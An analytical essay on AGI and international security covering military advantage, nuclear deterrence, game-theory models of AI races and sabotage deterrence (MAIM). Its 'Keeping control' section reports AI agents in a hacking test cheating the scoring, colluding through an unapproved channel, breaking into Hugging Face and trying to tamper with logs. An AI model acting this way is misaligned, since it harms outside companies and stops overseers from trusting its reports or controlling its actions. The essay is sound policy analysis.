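Even a perfect strategist would lose some battles, as the political scientist Alex Weisiger argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an essay for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can take a northern or a southern road, and the defender has only enough troops to hold one. If the defender tosses a coin to choose, the attacker gets through half the time, however clever its planner is.

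Weisiger's historical example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940. The plan relied on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If French and British generals had recognised the deception sooner, they might have cut off and surrounded the advancing army. An AGI might have identified this plan as the best gamble available, but it could still have failed.

Speed also has limits. Modern weapons destroy concentrated forces, so defenders spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and simple netting. Weisiger expects an army with AGI to lose equipment constantly, so its success would depend on how fast it could replace those losses. He also notes that the United States had overwhelming military superiority in Iraq and Afghanistan but could not impose the governments it wanted. People who suspected that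 every persuasive message came from an enemy's AI might resist even harder.

He concludes that going first would bring only modest advantages. This is convincing for a single battle but less so for a long war, because small advantages add up. A side with a 60 per cent chance of winning each of 101 independent battles has about a 98 per cent chance of winning most of them. A superintelligence might also find a third option.

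Pruet and colleagues describe another way a better planner could suddenly gain an advantage. Some moves look good at first but turn out badly several steps later. A side that can reliably look ten steps ahead can set traps that a side looking only six steps ahead cannot see. The advantage jumps once the planner can look far enough ahead to see how the trap ends. However, real wars involve far more chance and hidden information than a game, which makes it harder for anyone to plan ten steps ahead.

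### Nuclear retaliation

Fearon's main argument is that AGI would not remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence. To escape retaliation, its owner would have to destroy a rival's weapons, stop the rival from using them or block them on the way. His objections are roughly these:

| Aim | What would have to be true | How the rival could respond |
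|---|---|---|
| Destroy the weapons | The attacker finds and hits nearly every submarine, launcher, bomber and hidden store at once | Add decoys, move weapons at random or put submarines in large inland lakes |
| Disable the command system | The attacker gets into isolated networks and destroys the weapons before the rival recovers | Isolate the networks more strictly and use codes printed on paper |
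| Block the weapons | Defences stop almost every missile and every other means of delivery | Use missiles that change course, underwater drones or bombs hidden in the attacker's country beforehand |

A disarming strike would also have to work the first time, because nobody can rehearse it. Backups for each step would help only if they did not fail for the same reasons as the originals. A superintelligence could simulate the attack millions of times and still not be sure that it had modeled the rival's submarines correctly.

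Some of these limits hold no matter how intelligent a machine is. If a commander chooses a submarine's route by tossing a coin in private, no machine can predict the result.

According to Fearon, nuclear weapons turned major conflicts from wrestling matches into auctions. The stronger side wins a wrestling match, but in this kind of auction each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can win. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A superintelligence that made its owner ten times richer would not change this.

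But the defenders in Fearon's argument need time to respond, and a sudden advance might not give them enough. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress, before the last of the US Navy's planned Columbia-class submarines had first deployed. This shows how far military planning could fall behind, although the rival could also use AI to make its submarines quieter.

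Fearon makes one large exception. He can think of no defence if AI could brainwash or blackmail the officers who control the weapons, or the leaders above them, though he considers this fanciful. Bostrom would take the possibility much more seriously, because his definition of superintelligence includes social skill far above any person's. Much of the disagreement about nuclear weapons is therefore about whether any intelligence, however great, could reliably persuade people to give up their country's defences.

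If nobody can prevent nuclear retaliation, it is the biggest obstacle to decisive advantage. But most states have no nuclear weapons, so the owner of a superintelligence might still dominate many of them unless a nuclear power protected them.

### Keeping control

The owner must also be able to trust the system. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through a channel OpenAI had not approved. Within four hours they found a general way to cheat on the test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring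 system to accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. There was no sign that they wanted power for themselves, and OpenAI discovered what had happened. But even a narrow goal, such as a better score, led them to attack an outside company and interfere with the records their supervisors relied on. A government that used thousands of copies of a system to check one another could face the same problem, because the copies might cooperate instead.

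The fault extended beyond one company's product. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Martin adds that models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta reached real systems during security tests that summer.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI with familiar engineering methods, such as audits, automatic shut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. OpenAI's agents got past one such method, isolation, though better isolation might have held. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at finding weaknesses, and its owner might not get another chance to fix them.

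Caution would also use up the leader's advantage. If officers check every plan, the system can act only as fast as they can read, but if they don't, they risk acting on a plan that serves some goal of the system's own. Brundage expects competition to push developers towards the risky choice. He notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow them to relax safeguards if competitors do. A country several years ahead could test its system for a year and keep a lead, but a country three months ahead could not.

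It is also unclear who the owner would be. A private company would probably build the system, and Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may doubt Washington's ability to control it. Fearon cites work by Davidson and two colleagues on the possibility that a company's leaders, or a head of state, could secretly make a large AI workforce loyal to themselves. They could then seize control of the government, even in a country that had won the race.

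### Slower routes to dominance

AI could change the balance of power without a sudden victory. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND listed five national security problems that AGI might cause in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). Fearon responded to each:

| Problem | Fearon's view |
|---|---|
| Sudden "wonder weapons" give the first country a decisive advantage | Too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race |
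| A broad shift changes the balance of power | Also too unlikely to justify one |
| People without expertise can develop weapons of mass destruction | Deserves more attention |
| AI systems with their own agency threaten security | No settled view |
| Strategic instability increases | Deserves more attention, to some extent |

He is less persuasive when he dismisses a broad shift than when he argues against wonder weapons. He shows that a rich country cannot safely conquer a nuclear power, but countries also compete for allies, markets and control of the seas. Pruet and colleagues point out that general advances have often mattered more than particular weapons. The marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude, was meant for trade, but it also helped European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

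Economic growth could have a similar effect. Pruet and colleagues cite a model by Epoch AI in which AI doubles the world's productivity in three years if AGI needs a training run 2,500 times larger than any so far. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one doubles its output every three years while the other grows at 3 per cent a year. After nine years, the slower country's economy would be about a sixth as large. If it adopted the same technology three years late, it would instead fall to about half the leader's size and stay there. In a slow race, how quickly a country adopts AI may matter more than whether that country invented it.

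China seems to be betting on adoption. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and do not aim at AGI. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, contrasts China's targeted investments in manufacturing and consumer products with America's enormous spending on the most advanced models. China may have the wrong priorities if superintelligence is close, but the American investment may bring little strategic advantage if superintelligence is far off or slow to spread.

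Computing power could determine how much each country gains, because it limits how many AI workers a country can run. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring both a country's total capacity to run AI and how long its government would need to redirect that capacity in an emergency. The United States has far more computers than China, but private companies own most of them. In a two-week crisis, a smaller supply that the government could use immediately might be more useful than a larger one that took time to redirect.

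Anthropic argues that the countries where developers build the most capable systems will shape the rules for everyone else, and that these countries should be democracies. Shaping the rules would give them real influence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in persuading governments that American companies must stay ahead. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examines how Washington or Beijing could gain or lose power as AGI emerges, and concludes that having AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A country could lose power if, for example, it automated its economy so abruptly that mass unemployment brought down its government.

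A slow transition is also dangerous. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues in the RAND volume that the riskiest period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She thinks fast, visible progress could be safer, and that rivals might use AGI to predict how a crisis would escalate. Her argument depends on governments being able to see one another's test results and roughly how much computing each developer uses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which suggests that the most important progress may stay hidden.

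Mueller adds that leaders will act on what they believe AI can do. A government convinced that its rival is a few months from permanent dominance would have a strong reason to race or attack, even if Fearon and Weisiger are right that no such dominance is possible.

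## Why states might race: the game-theory models

A government may join a race for superintelligence because it thinks racing is the best response to what its rival might do, even if it does not believe that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is the usual tool for working out such responses.

### A race that neither side wants

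*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), describes a simple case in which two countries each choose between developing AGI carefully, which could include pausing for safety work, and accelerating with less attention to safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the shared risk of catastrophe.

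Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country has a 25 per cent chance of beating one that accelerates. If *c* is 1, the expected payoffs are as follows, with Country 1's first in each pair:

| *c* = 1 | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Country 1 does better by accelerating whatever Country 2 does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if Country 2 is careful, and 5 instead of 3 if Country 2 accelerates. The same is true of Country 2. Both therefore accelerate and get 5, although each would get 6 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

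If the two countries fear catastrophe more, so that *c* is 3, the payoffs change:

| *c* = 3 | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Accelerating against a careful rival now yields 5 instead of 6, so two careful countries have no reason to accelerate. The incentive changes when *c* exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the gain a country expects from accelerating alone, before counting the risk. Here that gain is 0.25 × 8, or 2.

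Even if *c* is 3, or 100, the countries could still race. Once Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 loses *c* whatever it does, so it may as well accelerate and get 3 instead of 1. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call this kind of situation a trust dilemma and argue that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

With these payoffs, a country should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is more than 2/*c*. That threshold is 67 per cent when *c* is 3 and 20 per cent when *c* is 10. Greater fear of catastrophe therefore makes restraint possible even between countries that trust each other very little.

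The calculation assumes that one racing country creates as much danger as two. If *c* were 3 with one racer but 6 with two, each country would get 0 from a mutual race but still get 1 from staying careful while its rival raced. Each country would then be careful whatever the other did. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility but do not model it.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

Many of these models derive from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which examines how much safety competing teams would give up to win. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster.

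Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. If *μ* is 1, dropping all precautions adds as much to a team's score as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. The chance of disaster is then:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
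|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity increase the danger and, more surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. If two teams know nothing about either's capabilities, each has an even chance of winning and so a good reason to make its own system safe. If capabilities are public, the leader takes only the precautions that its lead allows. With *e* at 1, a team that leads by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

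This seems to contradict Kreps's suggestion that visible progress could make the period before AGI safer. But the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once and cannot make agreements. In practice, an important benefit of visibility is that each side can check whether the other is keeping its agreements.

Armstrong and colleagues also limit enmity to 1, so losing is never worse than a disaster. This leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. A government that considered extinction much worse than defeat would have an enmity well below 1, and if its rivals felt the same, the race in this model would be safer.

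### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, allows catastrophe to be as bad as one likes, and finds that this does not slow the race at all. The model, first published in December 2025, uses five quantities:

- *V* is the value of winning.
- *I* is the investment that a state has to make.
- *D* is the cost of a catastrophe to each state.
- *p* is the probability of success.
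- *S* is the share of the prize that goes to the loser.

Tan compares the AI race with a nuclear stand-off, where *p* is the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before the enemy can retaliate. The attacker's expected payoff is *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*, while a state that doesn't attack keeps the peace and gets 0. Attacking is therefore worthwhile only if *V* > (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*.

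In the AI race, *p* is the probability that the system does what its owner wants. If the winner takes everything, so that *S* is 0, the state that deploys first again expects *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*. But the other state now expects −(1 − *p*)*D* instead of 0, because an AI that escapes control harms everybody. The expected harm from a catastrophe is the same for both states and cancels out, so deploying first is better than coming second whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*p*.

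| With *I* = 1 | Value of winning needed if *p* = 0.1 | Value needed if *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear first strike, *D* = 100 | 910 | 102 |
| Nuclear first strike, *D* = 1,000 | 9,010 | 1,002 |
| Deploying AI first, any *D* | 10 | 2 |

If nuclear war were ten times worse, a first strike would be about ten times harder to justify, but the severity of an AI catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy. Suppose that winning is worth 100, *D* is 100 and *p* is 0.1. A state that deploys first has an expected payoff of 10 − 90 − 1, or −81. If it lets its rival deploy first, its expected payoff is −90. It therefore deploys, although it would be far better off if nobody did.

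Tan calls the range between 10 and 910 the "suicide region", because within it a state deploys even though it expects a loss. A larger *D* widens the region by raising the upper limit.

The danger grows if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a state gives its own system a 15 per cent chance of working safely and its rival's a 10 per cent chance. Going first lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, that reduces the state's expected loss by 5, which is more than its investment of 1, so it would deploy even if winning were worth nothing. Tan therefore expects that a limited AI disaster could speed up the race by making both sides more afraid of each other's systems.

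All this depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will certainly deploy, and with the same risk. Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues model the decision to start racing, whereas the suicide region concerns a final decision when the rival is already accelerating. If the rival would deploy only with probability *q*, the expected loss from waiting falls to *q*(1 − *p*)*D*, and the value of winning needed to justify deployment rises to (*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*.

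With *p* at 0.1 and *D* at 100, even a 10 per cent chance that the rival will hold back raises the threshold from 10 to 100. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if America does not. The threshold is then 730, not far below the nuclear figure of 910. States in an AI race therefore have a similar reason for restraint to those in a nuclear stand-off, unless each side is sure that the other will go ahead. Tan does not show that the United States and China are that sure.

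### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider rivals of unequal strength. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose once between pausing for maximum safety and racing, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. Four quantities affect the choice:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far ahead the frontrunner is.
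- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good a safe win is.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, determines how reliably the stronger side wins.

If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/*σ*)), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Racing against a rival that pauses is worth an extra 0.15 of capability. With *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, the equations give four kinds of situation, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

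| World | Stable outcome | Equal rivals | Frontrunner ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | *C* from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 3.6 |

Equal rivals face the same choices as the two countries in Abraham and colleagues' model, except that they will pause without any trust if catastrophe is bad enough. A lead of 0.2 gives the frontrunner an 88 per cent chance of winning when both sides pause or both race. It can therefore risk pausing, and would rather not add to the danger. The laggard will probably lose unless it cuts corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes similar behaviour by players in a repeated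 game, though they risk far less than a government does.

If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, equal rivals can agree to pause once *C* is above 0.8, and above 5.9 they will pause even without trust. Doubling the uncertainty, *σ*, has an even larger effect, with thresholds of 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but one side always wins in their equations, so *σ* measures luck. When luck matters more, cutting corners is less likely to decide the race.

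Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly fear losing control. They cite warnings from researchers, American opinion polls and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and it reveals little about how Chinese leaders compare catastrophe with defeat, which matters just as much in the model.

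### Repeated play and pre-emption

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), begins with a prisoner's dilemma that the United States and China play once. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both states choose sabotage. Root then adds sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play in which each government can change its policy in response to the other, and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or systems that pursue the wrong goals.

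Abraham and colleagues are more hopeful about repeated play. In their version, each round has some chance of producing AGI, and until then the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once.

In the first payoff table, *c* is 1 and two countries that choose only once will race. Suppose that each round without AGI is worth 0.5 to each of two careful countries, 0.3 to each of two accelerating ones, and 0.7 to a country that accelerates alone. The threat keeps both countries careful as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below 50 per cent. If the chance is higher, the game will probably end before the punishment has reduced the cheater's payoff much.

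A round is roughly the time a country needs to notice its rival accelerating and respond. Detecting the acceleration in a month instead of a year would therefore make cooperation easier, because AGI would be less likely to arrive before the country could respond. By the same reasoning, an agreement becomes harder to sustain as AGI approaches.

Repeated play does not always prevent a race. If two accelerating countries earned 0.5 a round and two careful ones earned 0.3, the threat of a permanent race would never deter either country, because racing would be more profitable than restraint while it lasted. Whether Root or Abraham and colleagues are closer to the truth may therefore depend on how profitable careful development is.

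### What happens when the assumptions change

Most of these models treat each country as a single player, but private companies do most of the work on AI and compete with one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories in the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In an illustrative scenario, which is not a forecast, laboratories that race get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that is best for all three, they take 69 months, and the chance is about 4 per cent. Gan also finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all three. A deal between Washington and Beijing would therefore do little if either government could not control its own companies.

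Governments also do not know how large the risk is, and they are likely to disagree about it, since even experts do. According to Roussel and colleagues, between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers in a large survey thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Suppose Country 1 thinks *c* is 1 and Country 2 thinks it is 3. Country 1 will accelerate whatever Country 2 does, and Country 2, if it knows this, will accelerate too, so the less worried government decides the outcome for both.

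A smaller prize weakens the case for racing in all the models, but by very different amounts. In Abraham and colleagues' two-country model, raising the value of second place from 2 to 6 halves the fear of catastrophe needed to make a careful agreement stable. If second place were better than first, as Mueller thinks it might be for China, neither country would want to accelerate even if AGI were perfectly safe. In Tan's model, giving the loser a quarter of the prize only raises the deployment threshold from 10 to 20, because the investment is so cheap that even a small advantage justifies it. The incentive to go first disappears only when the two states share the prize equally. If CNAS is right that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, the prize is smaller than Tan assumes, but perhaps not small enough to prevent a race in Tan's model.

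Most of the models also assume a clear finish line, but there may not be one if superintelligence arrives gradually. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh consider this case for two companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe. The companies can race ahead of that level, pause until it catches up, or advance in step with it. According to Gan's summary, a low risk of disaster allows perpetual racing, a high risk rules it out, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder.

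Companies that have gone far enough beyond the safe level do better to keep racing than to pause, even when advancing only as fast as safety allows is the better long-term plan. This is because safety would take a long time to catch up, and the companies would still face the risk of disaster while they waited. If states behave similarly, gradual progress gives them many chances to stop, but stopping becomes less attractive the longer they delay.

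Gradual progress also weakens Tan's argument, because no single deployment would decide the outcome and a state that waited could still respond. A fast intelligence explosion would make a single deployment decisive again. Whether states should expect to be trapped in a race therefore depends partly on how much advances in AI speed up further AI research.

### The triple risk

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a country that races takes three risks: its rival might overtake it, the race might start a war, and people might lose control of AI altogether. Earlier arms races also carried the first two risks, but the third is new, and winning the race would not remove it.

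Some people think the danger of losing control is a reason to race. Aschenbrenner argued that a comfortable American lead would leave time for safety work at the crucial moment, and would let the United States negotiate an international safety system from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan would work only if China let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then accepted American terms or was too weak to resist them. The American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety work, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. An American monopoly might also help a dictator take power in the United States.

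Judging by China's public statements and actions, they also doubt that it is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance almost entirely to American sources, many of them in the technology industry. On the other hand, Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. But a company's plan is not necessarily its government's, and China could hide a military programme, so the public evidence is inconclusive.

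Rendall and colleagues' strongest point is probably that talk of a race could start one. In the second payoff table, each country should be careful if it thinks the other is more than 67 per cent likely to be careful too. If American speeches about winning lowered China's estimate from 70 to 60 per cent, China would do better to accelerate, even though the technology had not changed. The United States could then cite China's acceleration as proof that it had been right about the race.

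The risk of war comes partly from uncertainty. Governments can't measure AI capability as easily as they can count missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. States have also attacked rivals because they feared a permanent shift in power. Rendall and colleagues think AI might not lead to such an attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because the leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. They think an attack would become much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. A government that wanted to stop it could bomb the data centres or try to disable them with a cyberattack, though it is unclear whether a cyberattack would be enough.

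## Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, proposed using the threat of such attacks to stop any country from racing to superintelligence. Three Americans wrote it: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD).

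The idea of attacking data centres predates MAIM. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, recalls a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wanted countries to agree to stop developing the most advanced AI, and to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. Under MAIM, states would threaten sabotage without waiting for an agreement, though the threats might lead to one.

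### Why success and failure are both threatening

If China learned that an American company was close to building a superintelligence, its leaders would have a reason to disrupt the project before it was finished. The United States might use the system to dominate China if the company kept control of it, and if the company lost control, the system might destroy China along with everyone else. Either outcome would threaten China's survival. The United States would have the same reason to disrupt a Chinese project. If both governments understand this, neither should expect a bid for dominance to succeed.

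Promises would do little to reassure the rival. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that Russia would not rely on an American assurance to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with no people involved, because it could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in ability.

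Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will deter each other by threatening sabotage, and they recommend that states try to make this stand-off last. Delaney separates these two claims, which are easy to confuse, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. A person could accept the prediction and still think the result would be terrible.

### The ladder of measures

The measures form a ladder, from mild and secret to severe and public:

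1. Spying on the rival's project.
2. Covert sabotage that spoils the training of a model.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or their power supply.
5. Wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

Starting with minor steps gives the rival a chance to back down, and each further step shows that the threats are serious. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar escalation ladder and suggests that such a standoff may be the default outcome.

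Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also set out conditions for keeping the stand-off stable. States should tell one another which projects would provoke them, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They should develop ways to inspect one another's facilities and to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that only runs a chatbot. They should also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that sabotage becomes impossible.

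The last condition is difficult to combine with another aim of the same strategy, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. A company would need security strong enough to stop criminals but weak enough for a foreign government to get through, and it would have to persuade its shareholders to accept that weakness.

### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name invites a comparison with MAD, but the two work differently.

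| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | AI sabotage (MAIM) |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | The rival's whole society | The rival's AI project, at least initially |
| When it would act | After the rival attacks | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| How visible the trigger is | Radar and satellites can detect missile launches | Outsiders may not see the decisive research |
| Whether the response is assured | Very nearly, if second-strike forces survive | No, because sabotage may fail or come too late |
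| Whether the victim can undo the damage | No | Often, by repairing data centres and restarting training |

The last difference makes the threat of sabotage easier to believe, because a leader would spoil a training run much more readily than destroy a city. But it also gives the rival less to fear, because the rival can recover.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable. They find that MAIM lacks a clear red line, a visible trigger, certainty about who attacked and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether a state could still respond after being attacked, whether its response would work and whether people would keep control of the technology.

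Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these tests do not apply, because MAIM depends on preventing a project rather than avenging an attack. A company that expects sabotage may be discouraged even if it could never prove who was responsible. This is a fair answer about prevention, but anonymous sabotage is a poor way to communicate a red line. If a training run fails for no obvious reason, its developers may blame a software fault and start again.

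### Watching a rival's progress

A state can time its sabotage only if it knows how advanced its rival's AI is. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that states can know this.

States are likely to count chips and data centres, which are large and fairly easy to see, but a better algorithm may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built for much less than leading American models cost. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Progress could also come too suddenly for spies to report it in time, and they would have to watch many laboratories in many places. The spying is itself provocative, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the research too.

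Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and attack needlessly, or that it might miss a real breakthrough.

A rough calculation shows how common needless attacks could be. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has secretly automated its AI research, and that analysts would detect this 90 per cent of the time but raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when it had not happened. An alarm would then have only a 32 per cent chance of being correct. The government might still attack. If it considered domination by the rival four times as bad as the war an attack would start, and was sure the attack would work, it would do better to attack whenever the chance that the rival had automated its research was above 25 per cent.

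Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They want states to verify where chips are and to use AI to help inspect data centres. In the example, inspections that cut false alarms from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would raise the chance that an alarm was correct to 83 per cent.

Frightened states might attack even without a doctrine of sabotage. But a government with sabotage plans ready can act on a mistaken report much faster than one that has to start planning, so the same error is more dangerous.

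Events in 2026 suggest that monitoring is possible but limited. The American accusations of distillation show that officials follow some of what Chinese companies do, but that kind of copying leaves traces in American companies' records, and secret research in a Chinese laboratory would not. METR's investigation of Anthropic better shows how hard monitoring is, because even with inside access METR could not determine precisely how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would probably have worse evidence, unless it had deeply penetrated the company's computers.

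### Where to draw the line

Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions that deterrence normally has to meet.

| Condition | How well MAIM meets it, according to Abecassis |
|---|---|
| The rival can't do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | Doubtful, because general progress in AI also improves its ability to do AI research |
| Others can tell when the rival crosses it | Doubtful, especially from abroad |
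| States can state the line clearly | Not yet, because nobody has defined it precisely |
| The threatening state is able to act | Partly, but sabotage would probably only cause delay |
| It is willing to act | Uncertain for open attacks, though climbing the ladder could show resolve |
| The cost to the rival exceeds the gain | Doubtful if the rival hopes for world dominance |
| The rival weighs costs and benefits | Uncertain, since fear could make leaders either cautious or reckless |

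Abecassis considers the red line the main weakness. A rival can approach any line by "salami slicing", taking steps so small that none seems to justify an attack. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the threat of sabotage to persuade states to allow them. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they did propose a red line, which is a large number of AI systems designing the next generation with no human involvement. They expect this stage to last months or years before it produces superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never specified how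 destructive, yet no rival has shut down the American power grid.

The example is weaker than it looks because, although the threshold for a cyberattack may be vague, everyone would notice if half the country lost electricity. With AI research, it may be unclear both where the threshold is and what has happened.

AI progress in 2026 also looks more like a series of small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack, than a sudden jump. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the shorter research tasks they are given. If they later did 99 per cent of the work and one person approved the plans each week, the research would still not be fully autonomous. A government that waited for full autonomy before attacking might act too late, but an attack today would hit ordinary commercial research.

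### Delay and the Iranian precedent

Even a well-timed attack might not stop a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can resume from the last undamaged copy. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If sabotage destroyed 11 per cent of a country's AI computing power, and that power normally doubled every year, the country would recover in about two months. In the war games Abecassis has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either.

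Hendrycks and Khoja think today's projects are much more fragile than this suggests. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily underground. States could also block the supply chains for the best chips for months or years. Defending all of this would take money and time the developer could otherwise spend on research.

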